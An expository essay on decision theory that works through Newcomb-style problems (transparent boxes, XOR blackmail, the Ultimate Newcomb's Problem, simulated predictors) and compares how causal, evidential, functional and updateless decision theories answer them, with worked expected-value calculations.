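For a given set of probabilities and payoffs, V(π) is the same wherever the forecast enters, but the point of entry affects how much the agent can learn before it chooses. An invitation, the problem itself, or a glimpse inside the box may reveal the forecast. An EDT agent that takes one box while the forecast is hidden may take both once it knows the forecast. The same issue arises when a predictor sends extortion letters only to people it expects to respond in a certain way.

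### Moving the dependence from the probabilities to the payoffs

The same dependence can appear in P(s | π) or in U(s, π), depending on how the scenarios are defined. If the scenarios in the standard problem are "full" and "empty", their probabilities depend on the policy. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", as in the letters to Scientific American, their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 under either policy, and the dependence is in the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares use this second definition in their probability model, where the only chance variable apart from the agent's act is whether the prediction is accurate.

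In Sjölander's models, this is a general feature. An agent is a random draw of background factors, whose distribution doesn't depend on the act, and fixed functions then determine what would happen to that agent under each act. One can always rewrite a selection rule like this, usually in more than one way. Here is another version of the standard problem in which no probability depends on the policy:

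| Background state | Probability | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full under either policy | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box full only for a one-boxer | 0.98 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Box empty under either policy | 0.01 | $0 | $1,000 |

The expected values are still $990,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in two of the three states and worse by $999,000 in the other, so it doesn't dominate. A CDT agent objects to the middle row because the box is already full or empty by the time the agent chooses, and no act can change that.

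Counterfactual mugging can also be written with either independent or policy-dependent selection. If the scenarios are heads and tails, each has probability one half whatever the policy, and the policy affects only the payoffs, because on tails Omega pays $10,000 only to an agent that would have paid on heads. If "tails and Omega pays" and "tails and Omega doesn't pay" are separate scenarios, their probabilities depend on the policy. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 either way. Whether selection is independent therefore depends on how the scenarios are defined. From here on, a scenario includes what the predictor has done and what the agent sees, so a predictor that acts on its forecast makes selection policy-dependent.

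### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version by Gary Drescher, in which the predictor follows a full-box rule and fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the box was full. A predictor could instead follow an empty-box rule, and fill the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the box was empty.

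The agent can make two observations and has two possible responses to each, which gives four policies:

| Policy | Full-box rule, no errors | Full-box rule, 1% error | Empty-box rule, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| One box only if it is full | $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 |
| One box only if it is empty | $0 | $10,010 | $1,001,000 |

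Taking only the second box if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full, is the worst policy under the full-box rule. The predictor foresees that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, the same policy is the best. The predictor foresees that the agent would take only the second box if it were empty, so it fills that box, and the agent takes both.

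With a 1% error rate under the full-box rule, the four values are:

Always one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0

Always both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000

One box only if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000

One box only if empty: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000

Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify what the agent does when it sees an empty box. If it takes both boxes in that case with probability q, one-boxing when the box is full is worth $990,000 + $10q on average, and two-boxing when it is full is worth $10,010 + $990q. (Their paper misprints the $10,010.) One-boxing is worth over $979,000 more for any value of q.

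With the usual prizes, the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than chance for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, M the hidden prize and K the visible one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives (1 − R)(M + K) + RK as the expected payoff of an agent that always takes both boxes. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, expects RM + (1 − R)K. This is larger when R is above M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025 for the usual prizes. The threshold is lower than the 0.5005 for opaque boxes because the agent still collects the visible prize if the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

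CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, for an expected payoff of $11,000. When the box is full, they are choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and their choice gives them no further evidence about contents they can already see. An FDT agent that sees a full box supposes that its procedure returns "both boxes", concludes that it would then almost certainly be looking at an empty box, and so takes one box. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, updateless versions of CDT and EDT also take one box, while a version of FDT that updates on what it sees takes both. One-boxing here therefore comes from not updating, and doesn't require the logical notion of dependence.

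A UDT agent sometimes takes both boxes even when it can see that the second is full. Under the empty-box rule, it takes both if the second box is full and leaves the visible $1,000 behind if the second box is empty. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, this policy has an expected value of $990,990, but in one case out of a hundred the agent declines the $1,000 and gets nothing.

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 behind when the million is already visible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it is going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent that would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one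 that would refuse expects to lose $990,000. Subtracting these losses from $1,001,000 gives $990,010 and $11,000, which are the transparent-box values of "one box only if full" and "always both boxes". Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore needs a reason for taking both boxes other than the apparent absurdity of leaving the $1,000 behind.

CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves before the forecast to one-box if they see a full box, given the chance. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full. One could argue that such agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, and that this isn't a fault in their decision theory. Meacham finds this view in a 2004 paper by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and argues against it.

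### What accuracy leaves open

Some versions of the transparent problem specify neither rule. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, and its forecasts are always right. Whether this is possible depends on the agent's policy:

| Policy | Is the forecast right if the box is full? | Is the forecast right if the box is empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | Yes | No |
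| Always both boxes | No | Yes |
| One box only if it is full | Yes | Yes |
| One box only if it is empty | No | No |

An agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty will confirm whichever forecast the predictor makes. If the predictor fills the box for a proportion f of such agents, it is right about every one-boxer and every two-boxer whatever f is, so even perfect conditional accuracy doesn't determine f. The policy's expected payoff is $1,000 + $999,000 × f, where f is 1 under the full-box rule and 0 under the empty-box rule.

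Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this freedom as a form of control. A predictor that reveals its forecast can steer an agent by choosing which of the self-consistent forecasts to reveal. A predictor that prefers not to pay the $1,000,000 can show an empty box to every agent that takes one box only when that box is full, and its forecasts will still all be accurate. An agent can prevent this by always taking one box, because the predictor then has only one accurate forecast and the box has to be full.

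Always taking one box protects an agent that is unsure which of the two rules the predictor follows, and it costs little. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, taking the visible $1,000 when the second box is empty gains an average of $10 over this policy under the full-box rule, but loses an average of $979,010 under the empty-box rule. Taking the $1,000 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the agent's probability for the empty-box rule is below about 1 in 98,000.

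If an agent takes only one box when it sees that the box is empty, and otherwise takes both, every forecast of its choice will be wrong, however well the predictor understands it. MacDermott and colleagues describe two remedies. One, which they attribute to Meacham, is to ban such policies. The other is to have the predictor forecast the agent's response to one observation, as both the full-box and empty-box rules do. The second seems better, because a ban removes an option that agents plainly have, and that option is the best one under the empty-box rule. The general principle that MacDermott and colleagues give is that a forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. A decision can depend on the forecast that the agent sees, so a forecast that depends on the decision is circular.

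Demski and Garrabrant mention that the predictor could instead keep its forecast secret. It could also decline to approach such agents. Its record would then be perfect because its forecasts affect whom it approaches as well as what it puts in the boxes.

### Scenarios of probability zero

Suppose the predictor never errs and follows the full-box rule, and an agent whose settled policy is always to take both boxes sees a full one. This scenario has probability zero under the agent's policy, so the agent can't update on what it sees without dividing by zero.

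A UDT agent avoids the division because it doesn't update, but it still needs a response to the scenario. Under the policy of always taking both boxes, a full box has probability zero, so it contributes 0 × $1,001,000 to V(π). The probability is zero only because the policy takes both boxes when it sees a full one. A policy that takes only the full box sees a full box every time and earns $1,000,000. Under independent selection, by contrast, a scenario with probability zero under one policy has probability zero under every policy, so the agent can safely ignore it.

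EDT's choice here changes abruptly if the predictor can err at all. If the predictor is infallible, no agent that sees a full box takes both boxes, so two-boxing has probability zero given that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of EDT disregards acts with probability zero. An EDT agent that sees a full box can therefore only one-box, and it receives $1,000,000. If the predictor errs even once in a billion forecasts, two-boxing after seeing a full box becomes possible and is worth $1,001,000, so the agent would take both boxes. The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent's expected winnings fall to about $1,000.

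Allowing for a small error rate is useful because it gives every scenario in the transparent problem a positive probability under every policy. It also breaks the tie under the full-box rule between "always one-box" and "one-box only if full", which would earn the same amount with an infallible predictor.

An agent that allows for error can also make sense of the surprising full box. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.001 to the predictor erring 1% of the time, and the remaining 0.999 to the predictor being infallible. If it is certain that it takes both boxes, it can conclude from a full box that the predictor is fallible. If it initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both when it sees a full box, the full box is mainly evidence about its own choice, and its probability of taking both falls to about 1 in 100,000. The agent might also be a copy that the predictor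 is running to make its forecast.

But a small error rate doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it chose, and it then needs a medical check costing $1,000. An EDT agent that almost always takes $1 will associate taking $100 with cosmic rays, value it at −$900, and keep taking $1. Both acts have positive probability, but the agent takes $100 only when a cosmic ray hits. Demski and Garrabrant use a similar example to argue that adding uncertainty makes conditional probabilities well defined without making them reasonable.

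They also consider an agent that occasionally tries each act at random to learn what it leads to. Their example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft may go unforeseen and pay well, but a habit of stealing would keep the applicant from getting the job. The same can happen with transparent boxes under the full-box rule. An agent that normally takes one box, but unpredictably takes both 1% of the time, will find that when the box is full, it gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it concludes that it should always take both, a 99% accurate predictor will usually leave the box empty, and the agent's expected winnings will fall to $11,000.

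## When the agent's response decides whether a message or coincidence is seen

With transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects how much money there is to win. In XOR blackmail, her policy determines only in which cases she receives a letter about a misfortune she fears, and has no effect on the misfortune itself.

### XOR blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

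- The house has no termites, and she will pay when she receives the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay when she receives the letter.

The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. The predictor did not put the termites there, and paying does not remove them. If t is the probability of termites and the forecast is always right, there are four cases:

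| | Agent who would pay | Agent who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (probability t) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (probability 1 − t) | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The expected losses are:

Policy of paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Policy of refusing: t × $1,000,000

Refusing therefore saves $1,000 × (1 − t). Suppose that 10 houses in every 1,000 have termites. If all the owners would pay, 990 of them get letters and the predictor collects $990,000. If they would all refuse, 10 get letters and it collects nothing, but the same 10 houses have termites in both cases. Payers also learn no more than refusers do, because a payer can infer that she has termites when she gets no letter, just as a refuser can when she gets one.

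Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem with larger sums. Their agent is an artificial trader that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code asks for $100 million under the same kind of rule. The policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for the policy of refusing.

### Why only EDT pays

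An EDT agent who has received the letter conditions on both the letter and her act. The probability of termites is then zero if she pays and one if she refuses, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. Since t doesn't affect this comparison, she would pay any demand below $1,000,000, however rare termites are.

A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed at p, because her payment can't affect it. Refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × p and paying costs $1,000 more, so she refuses. An FDT agent considers what would happen if her procedure returned "pay" when she reads the letter. The letter would then arrive in different circumstances, but the house would be just as likely to have termites, so she refuses too. A UDT agent compares the two policies using her prior probabilities and also refuses.

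Suppose the CDT and FDT agents each have termites, receive the letter and refuse to pay. They still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, but that would make an infallible predictor wrong. The FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

The argument also works with a fallible predictor. Suppose t is 0.01 and the forecast is right 99% of the time for payers and refusers alike, so the letter is occasionally untrue. After reading the letter, an EDT agent puts the probability of termites at about 0.0001 if she pays and 0.5 if she refuses. She expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and about $500,000 by refusing, so she pays. She would still pay if the predictor were right only 52% of the time. With the 99% predictor, her policy costs her an average of about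 $980 and prevents no damage.

Defenders of EDT have a standard reply to the smoking lesion problem, the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". Before she chooses, a person can notice whatever inclines her to smoke, such as a craving. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence doesn't help with the letter. Paying is correlated with having a sound house because of the predictor's rule for sending letters, and the agent can't remove that correlation by knowing her own motives better.

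In his reference entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the scheme "blackmail" because that isn't what people normally mean by the word. The entry also describes a looser rule, under which the letter must be true but the predictor need not send one whenever it would be true. The predictor can then write to every EDT agent in town who has no termites and can afford $1,000. It has no such reason to write to people who would refuse, but it may send a few who do have termites a free warning to build up its credibility.

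### Paying to see bad news more often

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "managing the news", which means choosing acts because they would be good signs. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think XOR blackmail supports this charge, but that a case without an exotic predictor supports it better.

In their example, captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to release a prisoner, John (heads), or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

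The effect of paying is easiest to see with 2,000 prisoners, half of whom the captors will torture. If none of them pays, the doomed half see 1,800 red lights and the others see 200, so 90% of red lights appear to doomed prisoners. If everyone pays, the numbers are 1,890 and 290, and the share falls to 86.7%. An EDT agent who sees red therefore pays, because his probability of torture is 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't, even though the captors torture 1,000 prisoners in either case.

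The exact probabilities depend on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, and philosophers disagree about that. On one minority view, an EDT agent would have no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. An EDT agent then pays on all the major views.

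### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

A coincidence can depend on the agent's policy, just as a letter can. In Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem*, Box A holds a visible $1,000 and Box B holds a visible number, 1033. The Bank of Omega pays $1,000,000 if the number in Box B is prime and nothing if it is composite. Omega puts a prime number in the box if it predicts the agent will take only Box B, and a composite number if it predicts the agent will take both.

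Separately, a lottery draws a number at random and pays the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite. Today it also drew 1033. The agent has two minutes to choose and can't work out whether 1033 is prime, because a runaway trolley kills anyone who tries to factor it. Both banks will pay what they owe whatever the agent chooses.

The problem also stipulates that the agent has played a few thousand times before seeing the numbers match, "so this event is not suspicious". Omega knew the lottery number when it made its forecast, but it chose its own number independently of the lottery's. Its forecasts are right 99.9% of the time, even when the numbers match.

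An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about 1033. If it takes one box, the number is probably prime, so Omega pays and the lottery doesn't. If it takes both, the number is probably composite, and the lottery pays. If the 99.9% holds for each choice, the expected values are:

One box: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.999 × $2,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $2,000,000

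The EDT agent takes both boxes. So does a CDT agent, because its act affects neither number and Box A contains a free $1,000.

To work out what a policy is worth, one has to know how Omega picks its numbers, which the problem doesn't say. One commenter on the post fills the gap with a pool of primes and composites that the agent can't tell apart in the time allowed. Let there be 1,000 of each. The lottery draws any of the 2,000 with equal probability. Omega works out how the agent would respond to each number, given the lottery's number, and picks at random from those that would make its forecast right. Leaving aside Omega's rare errors, the average winnings per game are:

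| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Always one box | $2,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes only when the numbers match | $1,999,501 |

The last policy is the EDT agent's. When the lottery has drawn a prime, Omega can't show this agent the same number, because the agent would then take both boxes, which requires the number to be composite. Omega instead shows one of the other 999 primes, and the agent takes one box and wins $1,000,000. When the lottery has drawn a composite, Omega can show any of the 1,000 primes or the matching composite. The agent wins $3,000,000 if Omega shows a prime and $2,001,000 if it shows the matching composite.

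An EDT agent therefore wins the lottery whenever it sees a match, while an agent that always takes one box loses the lottery whenever it sees one. Both agents still win the lottery in half of all games. When the one-boxer wins it, Omega shows a different number and pays as well. The EDT agent's response to a match costs it $999,000 each time, but matches are so rare that the average loss is $499 a game. An agent that settles its policy in advance takes one box, whether or not the numbers match.

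### What the unsuspicious coincidence assumes

The problem stipulates that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's. As several commenters noticed, this can't hold exactly for an agent that takes both boxes only when the two numbers match, because Omega must then avoid the lottery's number whenever that number is prime. It can hold exactly for an agent that ignores matches.

Omega always shows a prime to an agent that always takes one box, so if the two numbers match, that agent can infer that the lottery number is prime too. This holds even when the numbers are independent across all games, because considering only the games in which they match creates a connection between them.

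From the history of a few thousand games, the agent can therefore infer that games without a match also take place and pay out, and that nobody picked this game because the numbers matched. With the pool of 2,000 numbers, an agent that always takes one box sees a match about once in 2,000 games, which fits the history well.

A match in the agent's very first game would be a different matter. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.01 that Omega copies the lottery's number whenever it can. For a one-boxer, that would produce a match in half of all games, against one in 2,000 if Omega picks at random. After a match in the first game, the probability that Omega arranged it becomes:

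(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005) = 0.91

*Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* (2021) leaves out the earlier games and, to keep the calculation simple, has Omega arrange the match whenever it can. Let c be the probability that the lottery number is composite. The values are then:

Always one box: $1,000,000 + c × $2,000,000

Always both boxes: $1,000 + c × $2,000,000

Both boxes only on a match: (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + c × $2,001,000

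At c = 0.5, these come to $2,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,500,500. The order is unchanged, but the EDT agent's response to matches now costs it $499,500 a game, up from $499.

Omega could also produce a match by choosing the day. One commenter on Soares's version imagines that it compares its forecast with the lottery number each morning, offers the game if the two are consistent, and otherwise waits until the next day. The agent then never sees two different numbers. A one-boxer plays only on days when the lottery has drawn a prime, and a two-boxer only on days when it has drawn a composite. What each earns depends on whether the lottery also pays on days without a game. With c = 0.5:

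| How the match comes about | One box on a match | Both boxes on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Omega picks at random from the pool (per game) | $2,000,000 | $1,999,501 |
| Omega matches whenever it can (per game) | $2,000,000 | $1,500,500 |
| Omega skips days, lottery pays every day (per day) | $1,500,000 | $1,000,500 |
| Omega skips days, lottery pays only on game days (per day) | $500,000 | $1,000,500 |
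| Omega waits for a suitable day, and the agent plays once | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 |

In the first two rows, the agent takes one box when the numbers differ. In the last two, taking both boxes is the better policy, and an agent that settles its policy in advance would choose it for the same reason it chose one box before. Its policy still has no effect on which number the lottery draws, but it now affects which draws count for the agent. In the third row, the skipped days pay out too, so the agent gains nothing by playing on days when the lottery number is composite.

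Another commenter concedes that Soares's version is underspecified, but argues that the missing details can't change the ranking of the three theories, except by producing ties. This seems right if Omega offers the game every day, but it is wrong if Omega can skip days. Only the history in Yudkowsky's original statement rules out skipped days.

### The defence that EDT would have committed itself

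Before the letter arrives, an EDT agent would agree with the refusers, because the probability of termites is t whatever she commits to. She would pay up to $1,000 × (1 − t) to bind herself to refusing, even after the predictor had decided whether to send the letter, as long as she didn't know its decision. But once she has read the letter, she would turn down a chance to bind herself even if it were free, because committing to refuse would now mean that she has termites.

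One could say, as with transparent boxes, that she does badly only because she can't bind herself. Isaacs and Levinstein are fairly lenient about a similar case, in which an EDT agent pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box before she chooses. They find this less troubling than John's payment because her dollar buys a later choice that she now prefers.

This defence works for anyone who anticipates the letter. Someone who has never imagined such a letter won't think to bind herself against it, and a predictor can always word the next one differently. She could commit in general to responding to every message as she would have wanted to before it arrived. But then she would make every decision that matters here by following that commitment, and would in effect have stopped following EDT.

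UDT has a related weakness. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. However, a UDT agent can work out the best policy after opening the letter, without having actually committed to it earlier, provided that she has kept a record of her prior and that prior gives such letters some probability.

Repeated play can partly replace a commitment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that an EDT agent who expects to keep playing will take one box on a match, because this is evidence that it will do the same in later games. With the pool of 2,000 numbers, taking one box looks about $999,000 worse in the current game and gains $499 in each later game. The agent would therefore switch to one box only if it expected at least about 2,000 more games, even if it were certain that its later choices would be the same as its present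 one.

### The objection that refusing ignores evidence

An agent who refuses still learns from the letter. She concludes that she has termites and calls an exterminator, so her refusal does not irrationally ignore the evidence, though it may seem to.

A letter sent to an owner who refuses to pay means that the house has termites, while a letter sent to one who pays means that it has none. A neighbour who sees the letter and thinks the owner equally likely to pay or refuse should leave the probability of termites at t. The EDT agent correctly infers from the letter that paying would mean the house is sound, but she is wrong to count this as a benefit of paying, because paying does not make the house sound.

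The objection seems stronger in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, where refusing to treat the match as special appears to lose the agent a lot of money. One commenter asks how taking both boxes could be a bad decision when 99.9% of those who do it on a match leave with $2,000,000, and 99.9% of those who take one box leave with $1,000,000. The figures are right, but they cover only the games with a match, and each policy produces matches on different days. Isaacs and Levinstein make the same criticism of John's payment. Payers suffer less torture per red light, but only because they see more red lights, and each prisoner's chance of torture is the same either way.

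Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which an agent does better by not acting on what she knows, although nobody predicts her choice. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has his own reasons to answer honestly. If Alice draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she shows every low card, he can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. Under this better policy, Alice keeps a low card hidden even though she can see that showing it would save her 25 cents.

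The case for refusing to pay depends on the belief that t is the same for payers and refusers, which the agent can't confirm from the letter. If the chance that the predictor infests a refuser's sound house were more than 1 in 1,000, paying $1,000 would be the cheaper policy.

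## Predictors that work by running a copy of the agent

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by simulating the agent in the same situation and watching what the simulation does. If the simulation is good enough, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. This method of prediction therefore adds a scenario to the problem, in which the agent is the simulation. Her choice determines which boxes she takes home if she is real, and whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real agent's opaque box if she is simulated.

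This makes a difference to CDT, because the simulated choice comes before the filling of the box and causes it. Taking one box costs the real agent $1,000 if she herself is making the choice, and gains her $1,000,000 if her simulation is making it. Neither option is now better in every case. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is worth more by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

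and a CDT agent takes one box. She would do so as long as her probability of being the simulation was above 1 in 1,001.

An EDT agent also takes one box. Neal calculates the agent's advantage from one-boxing as $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. At high accuracy this is about twice the CDT figure, because a CDT agent counts only what a single choice causes, while an EDT agent also treats that choice as evidence that the other version of the agent chooses the same way.

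The extra scenario also matters in problems where the agent has already seen something discouraging. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega makes its forecast by simulating an agent who sees heads. An agent who sees heads may then be the real one after heads or the simulated one after tails. If she thinks these equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss. A CDT agent therefore pays, without having to ignore what she has seen. With transparent boxes, she has a similar reason to take only one box when she sees $1,000,000, since the money may exist only in the simulation.

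### A predictor that simulates only on tails

The probability of one half assumed exactly one simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a predictor that simulates the agent only if a fair coin lands tails. It then fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box with probability one half. Its forecast is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, so its accuracy is 75%. Before the toss, the expected payoff is $750,000 for a policy of one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

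The agent faces one choice on heads and two on tails, once as a simulation and once for real. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin and can't remember whether she has woken before. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe about the coin, and the same two answers are available here:

| Where the agent may be | Each choice point counts equally | Each coin result keeps probability 1/2 |
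|---|---|---|
| Heads, real | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, real | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, simulated | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The first rule, "thirding", makes the probability of each position proportional to the expected number of times the agent occupies it. The second, "halfing", starts from the fact that she was certain to face the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them tells her nothing about the coin. For a CDT agent, the advantage of one-boxing is:

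Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667

Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

She takes one box under both rules, but only because the hidden prize is so large. If the prize were $2,500, a policy of one-boxing would be worth $1,875 in advance and a policy of two-boxing $1,625. Thirding would still favour one-boxing by $167, but halfing would favour two-boxing by $125, so a CDT agent who used halfing would choose the worse policy.

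Thirding agrees with the advance calculation because the agent makes 1.5 choices on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between the two policies. They also agree at other accuracies. If the predictor simulates with probability σ and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy is (1 + σ)/2. Under thirding, a CDT agent takes one box when σ is above 0.001, which means accuracy is above 0.5005, EDT's threshold for the standard problem. Under halfing, the accuracy threshold is about 0.501.

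### Whether the simulation cares about the real agent's money

All these calculations assume that an agent who turned out to be simulated would want the real agent to be rich. The simulation gets no money, and the predictor presumably switches it off after it chooses. An agent who wouldn't care about the real agent if she were simulated should choose as though she were real, because her choice affects what she wants only if she is real. An agent following CDT then takes both boxes again.

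Neal finds such indifference bizarre because the simulated agent has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that anyone can coherently care about "me" but not at all about someone who closely resembles me. Who I am changes from minute to minute, so the same attitude would mean not caring about my own future self.

This last argument is weaker than the others. A person may care about her future self because it will grow out of her present body and thoughts, and the real agent won't grow out of the simulation. But an agent who follows CDT can take one box without caring about the real agent as much as herself. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, she takes one box as long as, when simulated, she values a dollar for the real agent more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for herself. A strictly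 selfish agent would still take both boxes.

### Agents who reason alike without being copies

In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when exact copies of the agent make every other choice in a problem, CDT with thirding always allows the policy that is best in advance. CDT "allows" a policy if an agent who expects to follow it at every other choice point has no reason to depart from it at her current one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines how far this result extends to dependants that are not copies.

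Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason in similar ways. Theodora wakes twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea's score is 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

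F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is not a copy, since she would still defect one time in six if Dorothea always cooperated. But a collection of copies would produce exactly the same formula. Theodora behaves as if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Two awakenings make six simulations, so under thirding Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of them and 1/7 to being herself. The results for four policies are:

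| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected score in advance | Does CDT allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88. CDT allows it, but also allows her always to defect, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy. The paper proves that, in general, given the right beliefs about simulations, CDT allows exactly those policies at which the payoff expected in advance has no upward slope in the direction of any act. The best policy always meets this condition, but so can a lower local maximum, or a local minimum where the slope is zero. CDT therefore permits the best policy but does not necessarily lead an agent to it.

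The result also depends on F, the function that maps the agent's policy to the dependant's behaviour. A finite number of simulations can reproduce this behaviour exactly only if F is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. If F is only continuous, simulations can approximate the behaviour as closely as one likes, and as the approximations improve, some of the policies that CDT allows in them approach the best policies in the original problem.

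If F is differentiable, the agent can do without simulations. The paper's method, called Generalised Generalised Thirding, weights each choice point by how strongly behaviour there responds to a small change in the agent's policy. It also treats her act at that point as shifting the dependant's behaviour instead of fixing it. In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating at each awakening is √(0.8p + 0.1), a square root that no finite set of simulations can produce. The method assigns Dorothea a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora. Cooperating then gains her 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 of a point, so CDT allows her always to cooperate, which is the best policy.

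The meaning of these probabilities is less clear. If the first version included a fourth simulation at each awakening, which Theodora ignored, Dorothea's probability of being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but CDT would allow the same policies. When the simulations are only a way of describing Theodora, there is no fact about which number is right. The probabilities make CDT's answer match the advance calculation, but they are hardly beliefs about where Dorothea is.

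"Best in advance" also has an evidential meaning throughout these results, in that the agent compares what she would expect to receive given each policy. If a predictor based its forecast on the agent's genes, a CDT agent who planned at any time after birth would still plan to take both boxes, because no plan could change her genes.

### Poisoned wine

The method fails when a tiny change of policy makes the predictor behave completely differently. In the paper's counterexample, an agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance that she would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and leaving the wine is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink.

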